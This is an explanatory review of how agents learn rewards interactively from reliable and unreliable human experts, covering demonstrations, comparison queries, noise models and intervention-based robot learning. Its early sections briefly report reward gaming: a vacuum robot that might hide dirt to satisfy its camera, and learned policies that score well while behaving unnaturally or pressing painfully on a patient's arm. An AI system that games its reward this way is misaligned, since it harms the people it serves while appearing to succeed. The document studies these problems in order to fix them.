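# Learning rewards interactively from reliable and unreliable human experts

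## Why an agent asks an expert, and what makes an expert reliable

Interactive learning from a human expert is a way to train an agent (a program that chooses actions) when nobody has told it exactly what counts as doing well. When the agent cannot decide what to do during a task, it asks a person who knows the task. In some methods, the agent asks what to do in its current situation. In others, it shows the person two outcomes and asks which is better. The simplest methods treat every answer as correct. An agent that allows for mistakes must also decide how much to trust each answer.

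### A driving task

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model made of states, actions, the chances of moving between states, and rewards. For example, Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, trained an agent to drive on a simulated highway with three traffic lanes and a shoulder on each side. The agent's car travels at a fixed 60 mph among cars doing 20 to 40 mph. The state is what the agent knows about its situation, which here is its own lane and the distance to the nearest car in each traffic lane. Its three actions are to stay in lane, move left or move right. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "move left if the car ahead is close and the left lane is free".

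The reward is a number saying how good a state, action or outcome is for the person. The agent looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. In symbols, the value of a state s under a policy π is

V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′),

which is the reward for acting now plus the average value of the states that may follow, shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

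Chernova and Veloso gave their car no reward. Suppose a designer added one that gives 1 point for each time step in a clear traffic lane and 0 for each step in contact with another car. Driving on the shoulder is legal in this game but shouldn't become a habit, so the designer gives it 0.9. The car can either spend twelve steps on the shoulder or merge early, which means one step of contact followed by eleven in a clear lane. Without discounting, the shoulder earns 10.8 points and the early merge earns 11. An agent that maximises this reward therefore hits the other car, because the designer ranked the three outcomes correctly but chose the wrong values for them.

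### Why the numbers are hard to write down

In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2009) give three reasons why people struggle to specify rewards. People find it very hard to turn "good" and "bad" into precise quantities, they have to do so for every state and action, and they easily confuse a state's immediate reward with its long-term value. For example, a spot beside a gap in traffic looks good because of where it leads, but its reward should count only what the spot is worth in itself. In some fields, experts more naturally use words than numbers. Weng, Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier point out in *Interactive Q-Learning with Ordinal Rewards and Unreliable Tutor* that a doctor will readily say a patient is "in a critical condition" or "doing well", but will be reluctant to put a number on it.

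A badly chosen reward value can also lead an agent to behave in ways nobody intended. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera detects no dirt, and so may cover the dirt up. They also mention cancer treatment, where no benefit can outweigh the patient's death. Standard algorithms can't handle an infinite penalty, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite one.

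Experienced practitioners can still struggle to design a reward. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners, all with advanced degrees, to tune the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Five could see only the total reward their weights gave to recorded landings. They adjusted the weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts. The other six also saw a score for how well their reward agreed with an expert's preferences. They averaged 44 adjustments, and their agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts. The size of this difference is very uncertain because the groups were so small, but tuning the weights was laborious for everyone.

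Language models now do much of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found that the rewards they write typically far surpass human-written ones, but that high scores could hide bad behaviour. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 trained policies passed 75% of the benchmark's own reward, yet the two raters, who also co-wrote the study, judged all nine unnatural. A policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well while at one point pressing on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Better reward code does not by itself supply the missing information about what the person wants, and asking is one way to get it.

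### Asking while acting

In the interactive loop, the agent acts until it reaches a choice that its current knowledge does not settle, then asks the expert, updates what it has learned, and acts again. In the driving task, the simulator pauses, the expert presses a key, and the answer becomes training data. In the method of Weng and colleagues, the agent first checks its own estimate of the expert's preferences and asks only if that estimate leaves the choice open, to save the expert's time.

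The alternative is to learn from a fixed dataset, which Wirth and colleagues describe as a single pass through the cycle. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to use human comparisons in training language models. The offline version has only preferences collected beforehand, while the online version can collect more during training.

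A wrong answer in a fixed dataset distorts what the agent learns, but when the agent learns interactively, a wrong answer can also change which questions it asks later. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect for comparisons, where an error in the learned reward changes the policy, the policy produces different trajectories (sequences of states and actions), and the expert sees those trajectories next.

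Asking questions one at a time also lets the agent adjust each question to the answers so far. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) describes this as an advantage over choosing all the questions in advance. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested adaptive questioning on simulated people whose preferences changed partway through. When the options had few features, one adaptive method recovered quickly from the change and beat random questions. When the options had many features and the change was drastic, adaptive questioning did no better than random, and sometimes worse, because it relied on answers that no longer held.

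### "What should I do?" and "Which is better?"

The answer to "what should I do?" is a demonstration. Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, use "demonstration" only when a teacher carries out the task. A wider sense, which also includes naming the right action, suits the driving example.

An agent can learn a policy from demonstrations without any reward. Each demonstration pairs a state with an action, and the agent learns to predict the expert's action in states it has not seen before. Chernova and Veloso trained a car to choose lanes this way. Because the aim was to imitate the expert, they had no "true" reward for grading the car, so they compared its lane choices with the expert's and counted collisions.

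A demonstration does not reveal the reason behind it. An expert who steers onto the shoulder to avoid a car may value the shoulder at 0.95 or at 0.99. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward that explains an expert's behaviour, but Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that no number of demonstrations can distinguish two rewards that lead to exactly the same behaviour.

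A comparison query gives direct information about the reward. Suppose a step of contact is still worth 0 and a step in a clear lane 1, and let x be the unknown worth of a step on the shoulder. The agent asks whether the expert prefers twelve steps on the shoulder or one step of contact and eleven in a clear lane. If the expert picks the shoulder, then 12x is more than 11, so x is above about 0.917, and this one answer rules out the designer's value of 0.9. If the expert also prefers twenty steps on the shoulder to one of contact and nineteen in a clear lane, x must be above 0.95.

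Comparisons can identify only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) say in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, because adding the same amount to the total reward of both options doesn't change the expert's answer. This limitation is often harmless. Skalse and colleagues argue that an agent that needs only a good policy can tolerate any ambiguity that leaves the best policy the same.

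Comparisons can also be easier for the expert. Liu, Shi and Sun note that people often find it much easier to choose between two responses from a language model than to write an ideal one. The advantage is less obvious for a driver, because pressing "left" is probably quicker than comparing two twelve-step journeys.

### Four kinds of expert

Suppose the shoulder is really worth 0.95, so that twelve steps there (11.4 points) beat the early merge (11 points). Four experts might meet the question like this:

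- A reliable expert picks the shoulder, and answers every other question correctly too.
- A noisy expert usually picks the shoulder but sometimes errs by chance, and may answer differently if the agent asks again.
- A systematically mistaken expert makes errors that lean the same way each time. Perhaps she watches a video in which a light touch of bumpers is invisible, so she always picks the merge, while her other answers are fine.
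- A reversed expert gives the opposite of the true answer to every question, for instance because he has misread the instructions and presses the key for the worse option.

Most methods for learning rewards assume an expert who is optimal or "noisily optimal", according to *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), although people routinely fall short of that. The usual description of the noisy expert is the Bradley-Terry model. With R(A) and R(B) for the total rewards of two options, the chance that the expert prefers A is

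P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · (R(A) − R(B)))).

The number c is the expert's precision. At c = 0 the expert is guessing, and as c grows towards infinity the errors disappear. For the highway question the difference in reward is 0.4. With c = 5 the product is 2, so the expert answers correctly with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 88% of the time. In the other 12% of cases, an agent that takes the answer as correct concludes that x is below 0.917 and rules out the true value of 0.95.

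Mistakes in this model are most common on close calls. At the same precision, the expert answers correctly only 62% of the time when the difference is 0.1, but more than 99% of the time when it is 1. Repeating a question also helps. If the agent asks the highway question five times and the errors are independent, the majority answer is right nearly 99% of the time.

None of this works on systematic error. When c is zero or more, the formula never makes the wrong answer more likely than the right one, so it cannot describe an expert who reliably prefers the merge. Asking her five times only makes the agent more confident in the wrong conclusion. But an agent that knows an expert's answers are reversed can learn a lot from them by flipping each one. Hosseini and colleagues therefore let the precision be negative. They aim to trust experts whose answers follow the reward, ignore those whose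 answers are unrelated to it, and flip the answers of those who consistently oppose it.

### Consistent answers and correct answers

It is tempting to judge an expert by whether the answers agree with each other. That can go wrong in both directions.

An expert's answers may conflict even when they are all correct. A driver with an obstacle ahead and free space on both sides can go left or right, and Chernova and Veloso note that people choose arbitrarily in this situation. Their agent receives conflicting demonstrations and keeps asking, although the expert has made no mistake. An expert may also have changed her mind between two answers that were each right when she gave them.

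Experts may agree perfectly and still be wrong, and the agent cannot detect this from their answers alone because the formula depends only on precision multiplied by the difference in reward. An expert with precision 5 who finds the shoulder better by 0.4 gives the same answers, with the same frequencies, as a reversed expert with precision −5 for whom the merge is better by 0.4, since 5 × 0.4 = −5 × −0.4. Adding more experts does not resolve the ambiguity, since the agent can still reverse the reward and the sign of every expert's precision together and fit the answers equally well. Hosseini and colleagues resolve it by assuming that reliable experts outnumber reversed ones.

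Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove more generally that a person's policy cannot be split uniquely into what the person wants and how well they plan for it. Favouring simple explanations does not reliably identify the true split, so some assumption about what counts as a mistake has to come from outside the observations. Calling an expert reliable makes such an assumption unless there is some independent check on the expert.

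When an expert's preferences conflict with a programmed reward, it may be unclear which is wrong. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports that five volunteers compared short clips of an agent's behaviour, with each clip's total reward displayed above it. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total because the higher-scoring one looked clumsy or indirect. These choices are systematic errors if the programmed reward is correct, but the paper attributes the gap to a flawed reward and treats it as the reason for learning from preferences.

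### Two settings that differ in more than reliability

Chernova and Veloso assume an expert at the task, while Weng and colleagues allow for an expert who errs. Comparing the two methods does not isolate the effect of reliability, because they also differ in what the agent learns. Chernova and Veloso's agent learns a policy by asking the expert for actions, and never sees a reward. Weng and colleagues' agent learns a reward and uses it to find a policy. After each action, its environment returns a rank such as bad, fair or good, and the agent asks the expert to compare sequences of these ranks so that it can estimate the numerical reward for each rank.

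*Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (Weng and Zanuttini, 2013) is a closer counterpart. Its expert compares sequences of the same kind and never makes a mistake. Another difference is that Weng and Zanuttini's algorithm computes a policy from a known model of the task, whereas the later agent has to learn by trying actions.

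## Asking a trusted expert for the right action

Chernova and Veloso's method, Confidence-Based Autonomy, trains an agent entirely from an expert's answers to the question "what should I do here?". The agent and the expert both decide which situations need an answer. The agent asks when it is unsure (Confident Execution), and the expert watches it act and corrects its mistakes (Corrective Demonstration).

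### When the agent asks

The agent's policy is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. Here the inputs are states and the classes are actions, such as "move left". For each new state, the classifier returns an action and a confidence score for that action. Any classifier that returns a confidence score can be used.

An agent may need help because a state is unfamiliar (far from anything the expert has demonstrated) or ambiguous (the expert has chosen different actions in similar states). Confident Execution has a test for each problem, and the agent acts alone only if the state passes both.

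To detect unfamiliar states, the agent measures the distance from its current state to the nearest demonstrated one. It asks the expert if this distance reaches a threshold, which Chernova and Veloso set at three times the average distance between a demonstration and its nearest neighbour. If that average is 2 units, the agent asks whenever it is 6 or more units from every demonstration. Checking only the classifier's confidence would miss some unfamiliar states. For example, when demonstrations form a ring, many classifiers are most confident in the middle, where the expert has shown nothing.

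To detect ambiguous states, the agent compares its confidence with a threshold that it works out from its own errors. It sets some demonstrations aside, trains on the rest, and predicts the expert's action in the ones it set aside. Each wrong prediction belongs to a decision boundary, the border around a region where the classifier picks a particular action. The threshold for boundary i is the average confidence of the wrong predictions:

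τᵢ = (1 / |Mᵢ|) Σ confidence(m), summed over every m in Mᵢ,

where Mᵢ is the set of states that the classifier wrongly placed inside that boundary. Suppose it wrongly predicted "left" three times, with confidences of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The agent then moves left unaided only when its confidence is above 0.6. If there are no wrong predictions, the threshold is 0.

Earlier methods used a single hand-chosen threshold for everything. Chernova and Veloso show why this works badly. In one of their examples, the classifier sorted every point correctly, but the threshold still marked 28% of them as uncertain, so the agent would have asked many needless questions. In another, two actions overlapped, and the threshold was too low to make the agent ask about the overlap.

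When a state fails either test, the agent pauses and asks the expert what to do. It stores the expert's answer with the current state, retrains the classifier, recalculates the thresholds and carries out the action. Before the first answer, the confidence threshold is infinite and the distance threshold is zero, so the agent has to ask. It keeps reading its sensors while it waits, and resumes acting on its own if a new state passes both tests.

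### Correcting a mistake afterwards

Corrective Demonstration deals with wrong actions that pass both tests, usually because the classifier has generalised too far. Each time the agent acts alone, it records the state in which it chose the action. If the expert sees that the choice was wrong, she enters the right action, and the agent stores it with that state. For example, if the car has come too close to the one in front, the expert can indicate that it should have changed lanes instead of driving on. From a penalty, the agent would learn only that driving on was wrong.

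The expert has to correct an action before the next one begins. The agent stores only its latest choice, so it attaches a late correction to the wrong state. When Chernova and Veloso tested corrections alone, they slowed the simulator from 5 frames per second to 2 so that the expert could time her corrections accurately.

### Results on the simulated highway

The test uses the driving task from the previous section, with five lanes (counting the shoulders) and three actions. Chernova and Veloso added noise to the car's distance readings. Even with distances rounded to whole numbers, the task would have more than 600,000 states, too many for an expert to label one by one.

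One of the authors was the only expert. All five versions of the training began with the same 300 demonstrations, which took about a minute of continuous driving. The authors tested each policy for 1,000 time steps on a stretch of road not used in training. A car that always drove straight and hit everything in the middle lane would spend 30% of the time in contact with other cars, while the expert never hit any.

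| How the demonstrations were chosen | Demonstrations | Time in contact with another car |
|---|---|---|
| Expert guesses what the agent needs | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Agent asks, single threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Agent asks, multiple thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Expert gives corrections only | 547 | 0% |
| Full method: agent asks and expert corrects | 703 | 0% |

The agent was better than the expert at choosing what to learn next. With multiple thresholds, it needed 504 demonstrations, compared with 1,300 when the expert had to guess which examples would help. Progress was also erratic when the expert chose. After 600 of the expert's demonstrations, the car had learned to prefer the centre lane but not to avoid traffic, and it spent 38.8% of the test in contact with other cars.

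Without corrections, a few collisions always remained. In most of them, the car merged too close to another car and touched its bumper. The agent was confident in these moves, so it did not ask the expert about them. Corrections removed the collisions, partly because training with them continued until the expert had nothing left to correct. Without them, training ended as soon as the agent stopped asking questions.

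Learning from corrections alone took 156 fewer demonstrations than the full method. The authors attribute the difference to questions about states where the agent would have acted correctly anyway. But an agent that learns only from corrections has to make mistakes first. It had 278 collisions during training, compared with 188 for the full method, and avoiding those extra collisions would justify the additional questions on a real car. The expert also has to watch it constantly. With the full method, 83% of the demonstrations answered the agent's own questions, most of them in the first few minutes, while corrections made up 73% of the last 100 demonstrations.

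The experiment is too small to rank methods with similar collision rates. The paper gives one final rate per method, and the difference between 1.9% and 2.7% is only eight time steps. The savings in demonstrations are much larger, but the expert knew exactly how the algorithm worked, and other experts might not get the same savings.

### Where the method trusts the expert

The agent stores each of the expert's answers as the correct action for that state and has no way to reject one. It also assumes the expert is right when it sets its thresholds, so it counts any prediction that differs from the expert's answer as an error, even if the expert was wrong. Chernova and Veloso acknowledge that the quality of the demonstrations limits the policy, and they suggest filtering out inaccurate demonstrations in future work.

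In her doctoral thesis, *Confidence-Based Robot Policy Learning from Demonstration*, Chernova (2009) states that the method assumes each state has a single best action and the expert demonstrates it consistently. If the expert is inconsistent, the effect depends on the kind of errors they make.

A driver who can pass an obstacle on either side may choose arbitrarily. If she presses "left" in ten of twenty such states and "right" in the other ten, no classifier can predict her next answer better than chance, so the agent's confidence there stays low however many answers it gets. Chernova notes that the agent would keep collecting overlapping demonstrations indefinitely. It cannot tell from the answers whether they conflict because both actions are good, its sensors are noisy or the expert made mistakes.

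The systematically mistaken expert cannot see when bumpers touch lightly and always merges into gaps that are slightly too small. All twenty of her answers are "left", and all are wrong. The classifier predicts them perfectly, so the confidence threshold for that action can fall to zero, and the agent merges without asking. She doesn't correct it because nothing looks wrong to her, so training ends on schedule and the car still hits bumpers.

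A different expert might catch the mistake if the agent asks about the right states. In *Active Advice Seeking for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Odom and Natarajan (2016) give the example of a demonstrator who crosses a grid and chooses wrongly in three neighbouring squares. Their agent groups similar states and asks which actions to prefer and which to avoid throughout a group, so a single answer can correct all three squares. The adviser can be someone other than the demonstrator. But the agent starts with the groups it is least certain about, and it may be quite certain about a group where the demonstrator has repeated the same mistake many times.

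### When several actions are equally good

Chernova and Veloso extended their method so that the agent would not keep asking about free choices. The agent collects the demonstrations that it cannot classify confidently and links those that lie close together into groups. If a group has more than three demonstrations and at least two different actions, the agent temporarily relabels the whole group as a choice, such as "left or right", and retrains the classifier with this extra class. In a similar state, it then picks one of the actions at random, in proportion to how often the expert chose each. The agent restores the original labels before the next update, so a choice based on too little data can disappear once the expert has given more answers.

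Chernova tested this on data from a small humanoid robot that had to walk around a post. She recorded 50 runs and presented them to each version of the algorithm in 20 random orders. The original version learned a complete policy, with no regions where it still needed the expert, in 20% of trials, compared with 90% for the extended version. The extended version also needed 67 demonstrations on average instead of 100, mainly because it requested fewer in places where either direction would work.

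The extension assumes that every action the expert has shown in such a group is valid. Suppose the expert correctly answers "left" eight times and mistakenly answers "right", into an occupied lane, twice. If the agent treats both actions as valid, it will steer into the other car one time in five. The original method would have kept asking the expert, which is annoying but safer. The extension therefore suits an expert who varies between good actions but can do harm with one who makes mistakes.

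### Inferring a reward from the same answers

A copied policy can also fail when conditions change. If a wet road makes lane changes take longer, the right moment to merge is different, but what the expert wants is the same. An agent that has inferred the expert's reward can work out a new policy for the wet road.

In *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) introduced a way to estimate a reward by asking an expert for the right action in chosen states. The agent asks the same question as in Confidence-Based Autonomy, but it needs three more things to interpret the answer.

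It needs a model of how actions change the state. With this it can take any candidate reward r and calculate Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It also needs a prior, which says how plausible each candidate reward was before the expert answered anything. Finally, it needs a rule for how the expert's answers depend on the reward. Lopes and colleagues use

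P(a | s, r) = exp(η Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(η Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over every available action b. The number η does the job that precision does in the Bradley-Terry model, and with only two actions the two formulas have the same form.

After each answer, the agent multiplies the probability of each candidate reward by the chance of getting that answer if that reward were the true one, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A wrong answer makes the true reward less likely but does not rule it out, and later answers can raise its probability again. This is better than storing every answer as correct. However, this method depends on a sensible η, which the designer has to set in advance unless the agent also estimates the expert's skill. Like the Bradley-Terry model, it cannot represent an expert who makes the same mistake every time.

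To choose its next question, the agent draws a sample of rewards that fit the answers so far and works out the best policy for each. If all these policies agree in some state, the expert's answer there would add little, however much the rewards differ. The agent looks instead for the state where the policies disagree most. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and counts how many of the policies give action a a probability in each interval. With μ(k) as the share in interval k, the disagreement about a state is

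H(s) = −(1 / |A|) Σₐ Σₖ μ(k) log μ(k),

where |A| is the number of actions. If half the policies go left for certain and half go right, H is log 2, or about 0.69. If they all go left, it is 0.

A small example from the paper illustrates the rule. The states are 21 points on a line from −1 to 1, and the agent can step left or right. The reward has a single peak at 0.15, but the agent does not know this. It begins with six demonstrations near the ends of the line, all pointing inwards. It then asks for the correct action at 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and the answers are "right", "left", "right" and "left". These answers place the peak between 0.1 and 0.2. The queries roughly follow the bisection method, which repeatedly halves the interval containing the solution.

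How much the agent gains by choosing its questions depends on how much one answer reveals about other states. On a grid of 225 squares with a single unknown goal, the agent needed about a third as many answers when it chose its questions as when they were picked at random. On a grid of 100 squares where each square had its own unrelated reward, choosing the questions brought no visible benefit, because an answer about one square reveals almost nothing about the others.

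### Useless questions and new conditions

Equally good actions can cause problems here too. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) examine a 2023 method that asks for demonstrations starting wherever the expert's next actions are hardest to predict. If several actions are equally good, the expert's choice stays unpredictable even when the agent knows everything about the reward. In their test, the agent kept asking about a "jail" square that it could never leave, and learned nothing. They also point out that the rule of Lopes and colleagues can favour a state where the agent already knows the best action but is unsure exactly how often the expert would choose it.

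Bajgar and colleagues choose the questions whose answers should reveal the most about the agent's own bad decisions. For each state and action, they estimate how much better that action might be than the one the agent would take now. The method disregards a state once the agent is confident that no alternative is much better, even if the exact reward is still unknown. They prove a bound on the expected number of demonstrations needed for a policy that is probably close to the best one. They describe this as the first such guarantee for active inverse reinforcement learning with an expert who makes mistakes. The proof covers tasks with finitely many states and actions, and the agent must know the expert's precision.

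Two rewards can be indistinguishable from demonstrations in one environment but require different behaviour in another. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) therefore lets the agent choose the conditions in which the expert demonstrates, such as the state of the road in a driving simulator. The agent first tries each available condition, then returns to those it expects to learn the most from. In the paper's experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that transferred equally well. This approach is practical when changing the conditions is easy compared with getting more of the expert's time.

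### Learning from people who step in

Both halves of Confidence-Based Autonomy have successors in robotics. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) separates methods in which the robot asks for help from those in which a person takes over at will. Many methods of the second kind still treat the person as completely reliable. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), for example, assumes that the expert always knows the best correction and demonstrates it accurately, and lists this assumption as a limitation.

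Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, allow for a person who errs. Their method also learns from the moments when the person does nothing. Someone watching a robot will probably step in if it moves fast towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter, and is less likely to bother if the jar is plastic. If they leave the robot alone, its behaviour was probably good enough. The model puts the chance of an intervention at

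P(step in) = Φ(Q(s, own action) − expected Q(s, robot's action) − k).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and k is the effort of taking over. The person has to guess the robot's next action, so the formula uses the average value of what they expect it to do. If k is 1 and the person's own action is worth 3 more than what they expect from the robot, they step in about 98% of the time. If it is worth only 1 more, they step in half the time. Once in control, they choose actions by the same noisy rule that Lopes and colleagues use, with η fixed at 1.

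Under the noisy rule, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between their log probabilities, so Korkmaz and Bıyık can write the whole model in terms of the person's policy, and the robot never has to learn Q. They train one neural network to copy that policy and another to represent what the person expects the robot to do, so the method produces a policy rather than a reward.

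In MILE's main test on a real robot arm, the arm had to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole. It could not do this at first. After four rounds of three attempts each, with a person stepping in when needed, it succeeded 80% of the time, while the comparison methods made little progress. In a separate study with ten people, MILE's model predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural network did. MILE also did best or tied for best on four simulated tasks, but this is weaker evidence because the simulated people decided when to step in by following MILE's own model.

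Newer data suggest that this model is wrong about when people intervene. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. The robot's current action was about equally good whether or not they stepped in, but they stepped in when the robot had stopped making progress over the preceding steps. Korkmaz and Bıyık had already acknowledged this limitation, since their model uses only the current state. The corrections were also worse than full demonstrations from similar people, and they did not reliably improve the robot's position.

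Late interventions have another drawback. If a person grabs the wheel just before a crash, the car learns how to recover but not how to stay out of trouble. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) measured the effect of delay using a simulated humanoid, with a program acting as the expert. With the same amount of data, prompt interventions led to an average reward of 4,165 and late ones to 3,343. To reduce this effect, they ask the expert afterwards to rate how late each intervention was, on a scale from 1 to 4, and use the ratings to learn which earlier actions to avoid. When they tested this with human experts on a simulated highway, 34% of drives ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85% when the car only copied the corrections.

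Teegavarapu and colleagues treat a correction as a hint about what to try. The robot learns from a reward for completing the task, plus a small bonus for actions that the person took during an intervention. It uses the bonus when choosing actions but leaves it out when estimating the value of later states. Otherwise the bonus would spread to earlier states and reward the robot for getting into the trouble that made the person step in. The bonus fades as interventions become rarer. On a two-armed task that ended with putting a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, the robot succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts, while the best competing method never did. On a pouring task, it succeeded in seven of ten attempts, compared with three for the best competing method.

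Teegavarapu and colleagues do not compare their method with MILE, and the two methods start from different information. Their robot can find out whether it has completed the task, so it can discover that a correction was poor. An agent that has only the expert's answers, like Chernova and Veloso's car, cannot check them this way.

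## Asking a trusted expert to compare outcomes

Weng and Zanuttini's interactive value iteration algorithm learns from comparisons instead of demonstrations. The agent has a model of the task and knows how the rewards rank, but not their numerical values, so a reward ranked "good" might be slightly better than one ranked "fair" or ten times better. The agent works out as much of the policy as the ranks allow, and when they don't settle a choice, it asks a trusted expert which of two collections of rewards she prefers.

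### Why ranks alone may not be enough

As in the driving task, getting the order of the rewards right is not always enough to find the best policy. *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011) gives an example with two states. In state 1, the agent can play safe, which earns a small reward and keeps it there. It can also take a risk, which earns a big reward but has a 50% chance of sending it to state 2. State 2 earns nothing and leads straight back to state 1. The discount factor is 0.5.

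If the big reward is 2 and the small one is 1, taking the risk is worth 3.2 and playing safe is worth 2. If the rewards are 10 and 9, taking the risk is worth 16 and playing safe is worth 18, so playing safe is better.

The problem arises only when there are at least three levels of reward. Weng proves that if every reward is either zero or one fixed positive number, the size of that number does not affect the best policy. A designer who only wants the agent to reach a goal can therefore pick any positive number as the reward.

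### Counting rewards instead of adding them

Weng calls a task of this kind an ordinal-reward MDP. The agent cannot add up "bad", "fair" and "good", but it can count how often it expects to receive each one. The value of a state then becomes a list of counts:

v(s) = e(s, π(s)) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) v(s′).

This is the usual equation for the value of a policy, except that v is a list with one entry per rank. The term e(s, π(s)) is a list with a 1 for the rank the agent receives now and a 0 for every other rank. The discount factor shrinks later rewards, so a "good" two steps from now adds γ² to the count of goods.

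In the two-state task, playing safe forever gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 small rewards. Taking the risk every time gives 1.6 big rewards and 0.4 outcomes with no reward. Let no reward be worth 0, the big reward 1 and the small reward x. Playing safe is then worth 2x and taking the risk is worth 1.6. The agent should play safe only if x is above 0.8, so it doesn't need to know the exact value of x.

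The agent can always set the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1 without changing the order of the lists it compares. Any two of these lists have the same total count, so adding a constant to every reward changes both values equally. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also keeps the order the same.

Turning counts into a single number makes assumptions about the expert. Only the discounted counts can matter to her, so a doctor who minds three bad days in a row more than three scattered ones does not fit the model. Weng also proves that suitable numbers exist exactly when her preferences over lists meet three conditions:

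- She can compare any two lists, and her preferences never run in a circle.
- Adding the same reward to both lists does not change her preference.
- Any advantage, however small, outweighs any fixed disadvantage if it is repeated often enough.

The last condition fails in the cancer example from the first section, where no benefit can outweigh the patient's death. Weng considers a rule that would allow such absolute priorities by comparing the number of best rewards first, and the number at the next rank only to break a tie. He rejects it because it would always prefer one reward of the best rank to a hundred of the second best.

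### Dominance, a linear program, then a question

Value iteration is a standard way to find the best policy when the rewards are numbers. It starts by giving every state a value of zero. In each round, it uses the values from the previous round to calculate what every action would be worth, and keeps the best action's value for each state. It stops when the values barely change.

Interactive value iteration does the same with lists of counts. It is hard to decide which of two lists is better, so the agent tries three tests, starting with the least demanding.

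The agent first checks whether one list of rewards dominates the other. List v dominates list v′ if, for every rank, v contains at least as many rewards of that rank or better. For example, three goods, one fair and one bad dominate two goods, one fair and two bads, whatever numerical values the ranks have. Neither list dominates if one has a good and a bad and the other has two fairs, because the first has more goods but fewer rewards that are at least fair.

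If neither list dominates, the agent considers every set of reward values that agrees with the ranks and with the expert's answers so far. It looks for the values that are least favourable to v:

minimise Σ (vᵢ − v′ᵢ) rᵢ over all rewards r that are still possible.

This is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. If the minimum is zero or more, v is at least as good as v′ under every possible reward, and the agent keeps v. If the minimum is negative, the agent swaps the lists and tries again.

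The agent asks the expert only if both attempts fail, which means that some possible rewards favour v and others favour v′. If she picks v, the agent adds the constraint Σ (vᵢ − v′ᵢ) rᵢ ≥ 0 and discards every reward that violates it. If she has no preference, she can safely pick either list, because the constraint from either answer allows the two lists to be equally good.

Each answer cuts the set of possible rewards along a flat boundary, so the set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides. With three ranks, only the value of "fair" is unknown, and the set is an interval. Adding a fourth rank, "excellent", leaves two unknown values, f (fair) and g (good). With bad at 0 and excellent at 1, these satisfy 0 ≤ f ≤ g ≤ 1, which defines a triangle.

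Suppose the agent asks the expert whether she prefers one fair and one good outcome or one bad and one excellent outcome, and she picks the fair and the good. Then f + g is at least 1, which rules out exactly half of the triangle. Since g is at least as large as f, g must be at least 0.5. The agent can therefore infer, without asking, that two good outcomes are at least as good as one bad and one excellent outcome.

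### How many questions the agent needs

Weng and Zanuttini prove that the number of questions needed to find an optimal policy is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. Comparing whole policies one by one would take far more questions, since a task with 50 states and 5 actions has 5⁵⁰ policies, or about 10³⁵. But a polynomial bound can still allow more questions than a person would be willing to answer.

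*Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* (Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues, 2015) presents three ways to ask the expert fewer questions and tests them on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent divides three units of computing resources between two servers as demand changes. In the other, it prompts a person with dementia through an activity such as handwashing, and has to help enough without being too intrusive. The table gives the average number of questions over 20 runs, and each row adds one change to the method in the row above.

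| Version of the algorithm | Server allocation | Care assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 188.65 | 169.85 |
| Delays questions | 108.9 | 114.7 |
| Also ranks questions | 86.9 | 77.85 |
| Also tolerates small early mistakes | 66.3 | 71.2 |

Together, the changes removed 65% of the questions in server allocation and 58% in care assistance.

Delaying questions helps because a later action may make them unnecessary. Suppose three actions lead, in order, to one good plus one bad, two fairs, and one good plus one fair. The original algorithm takes the actions in order, so it asks about the first two straight away. But the third list dominates both of the others, so an agent that calculates all three before asking anything doesn't need to ask.

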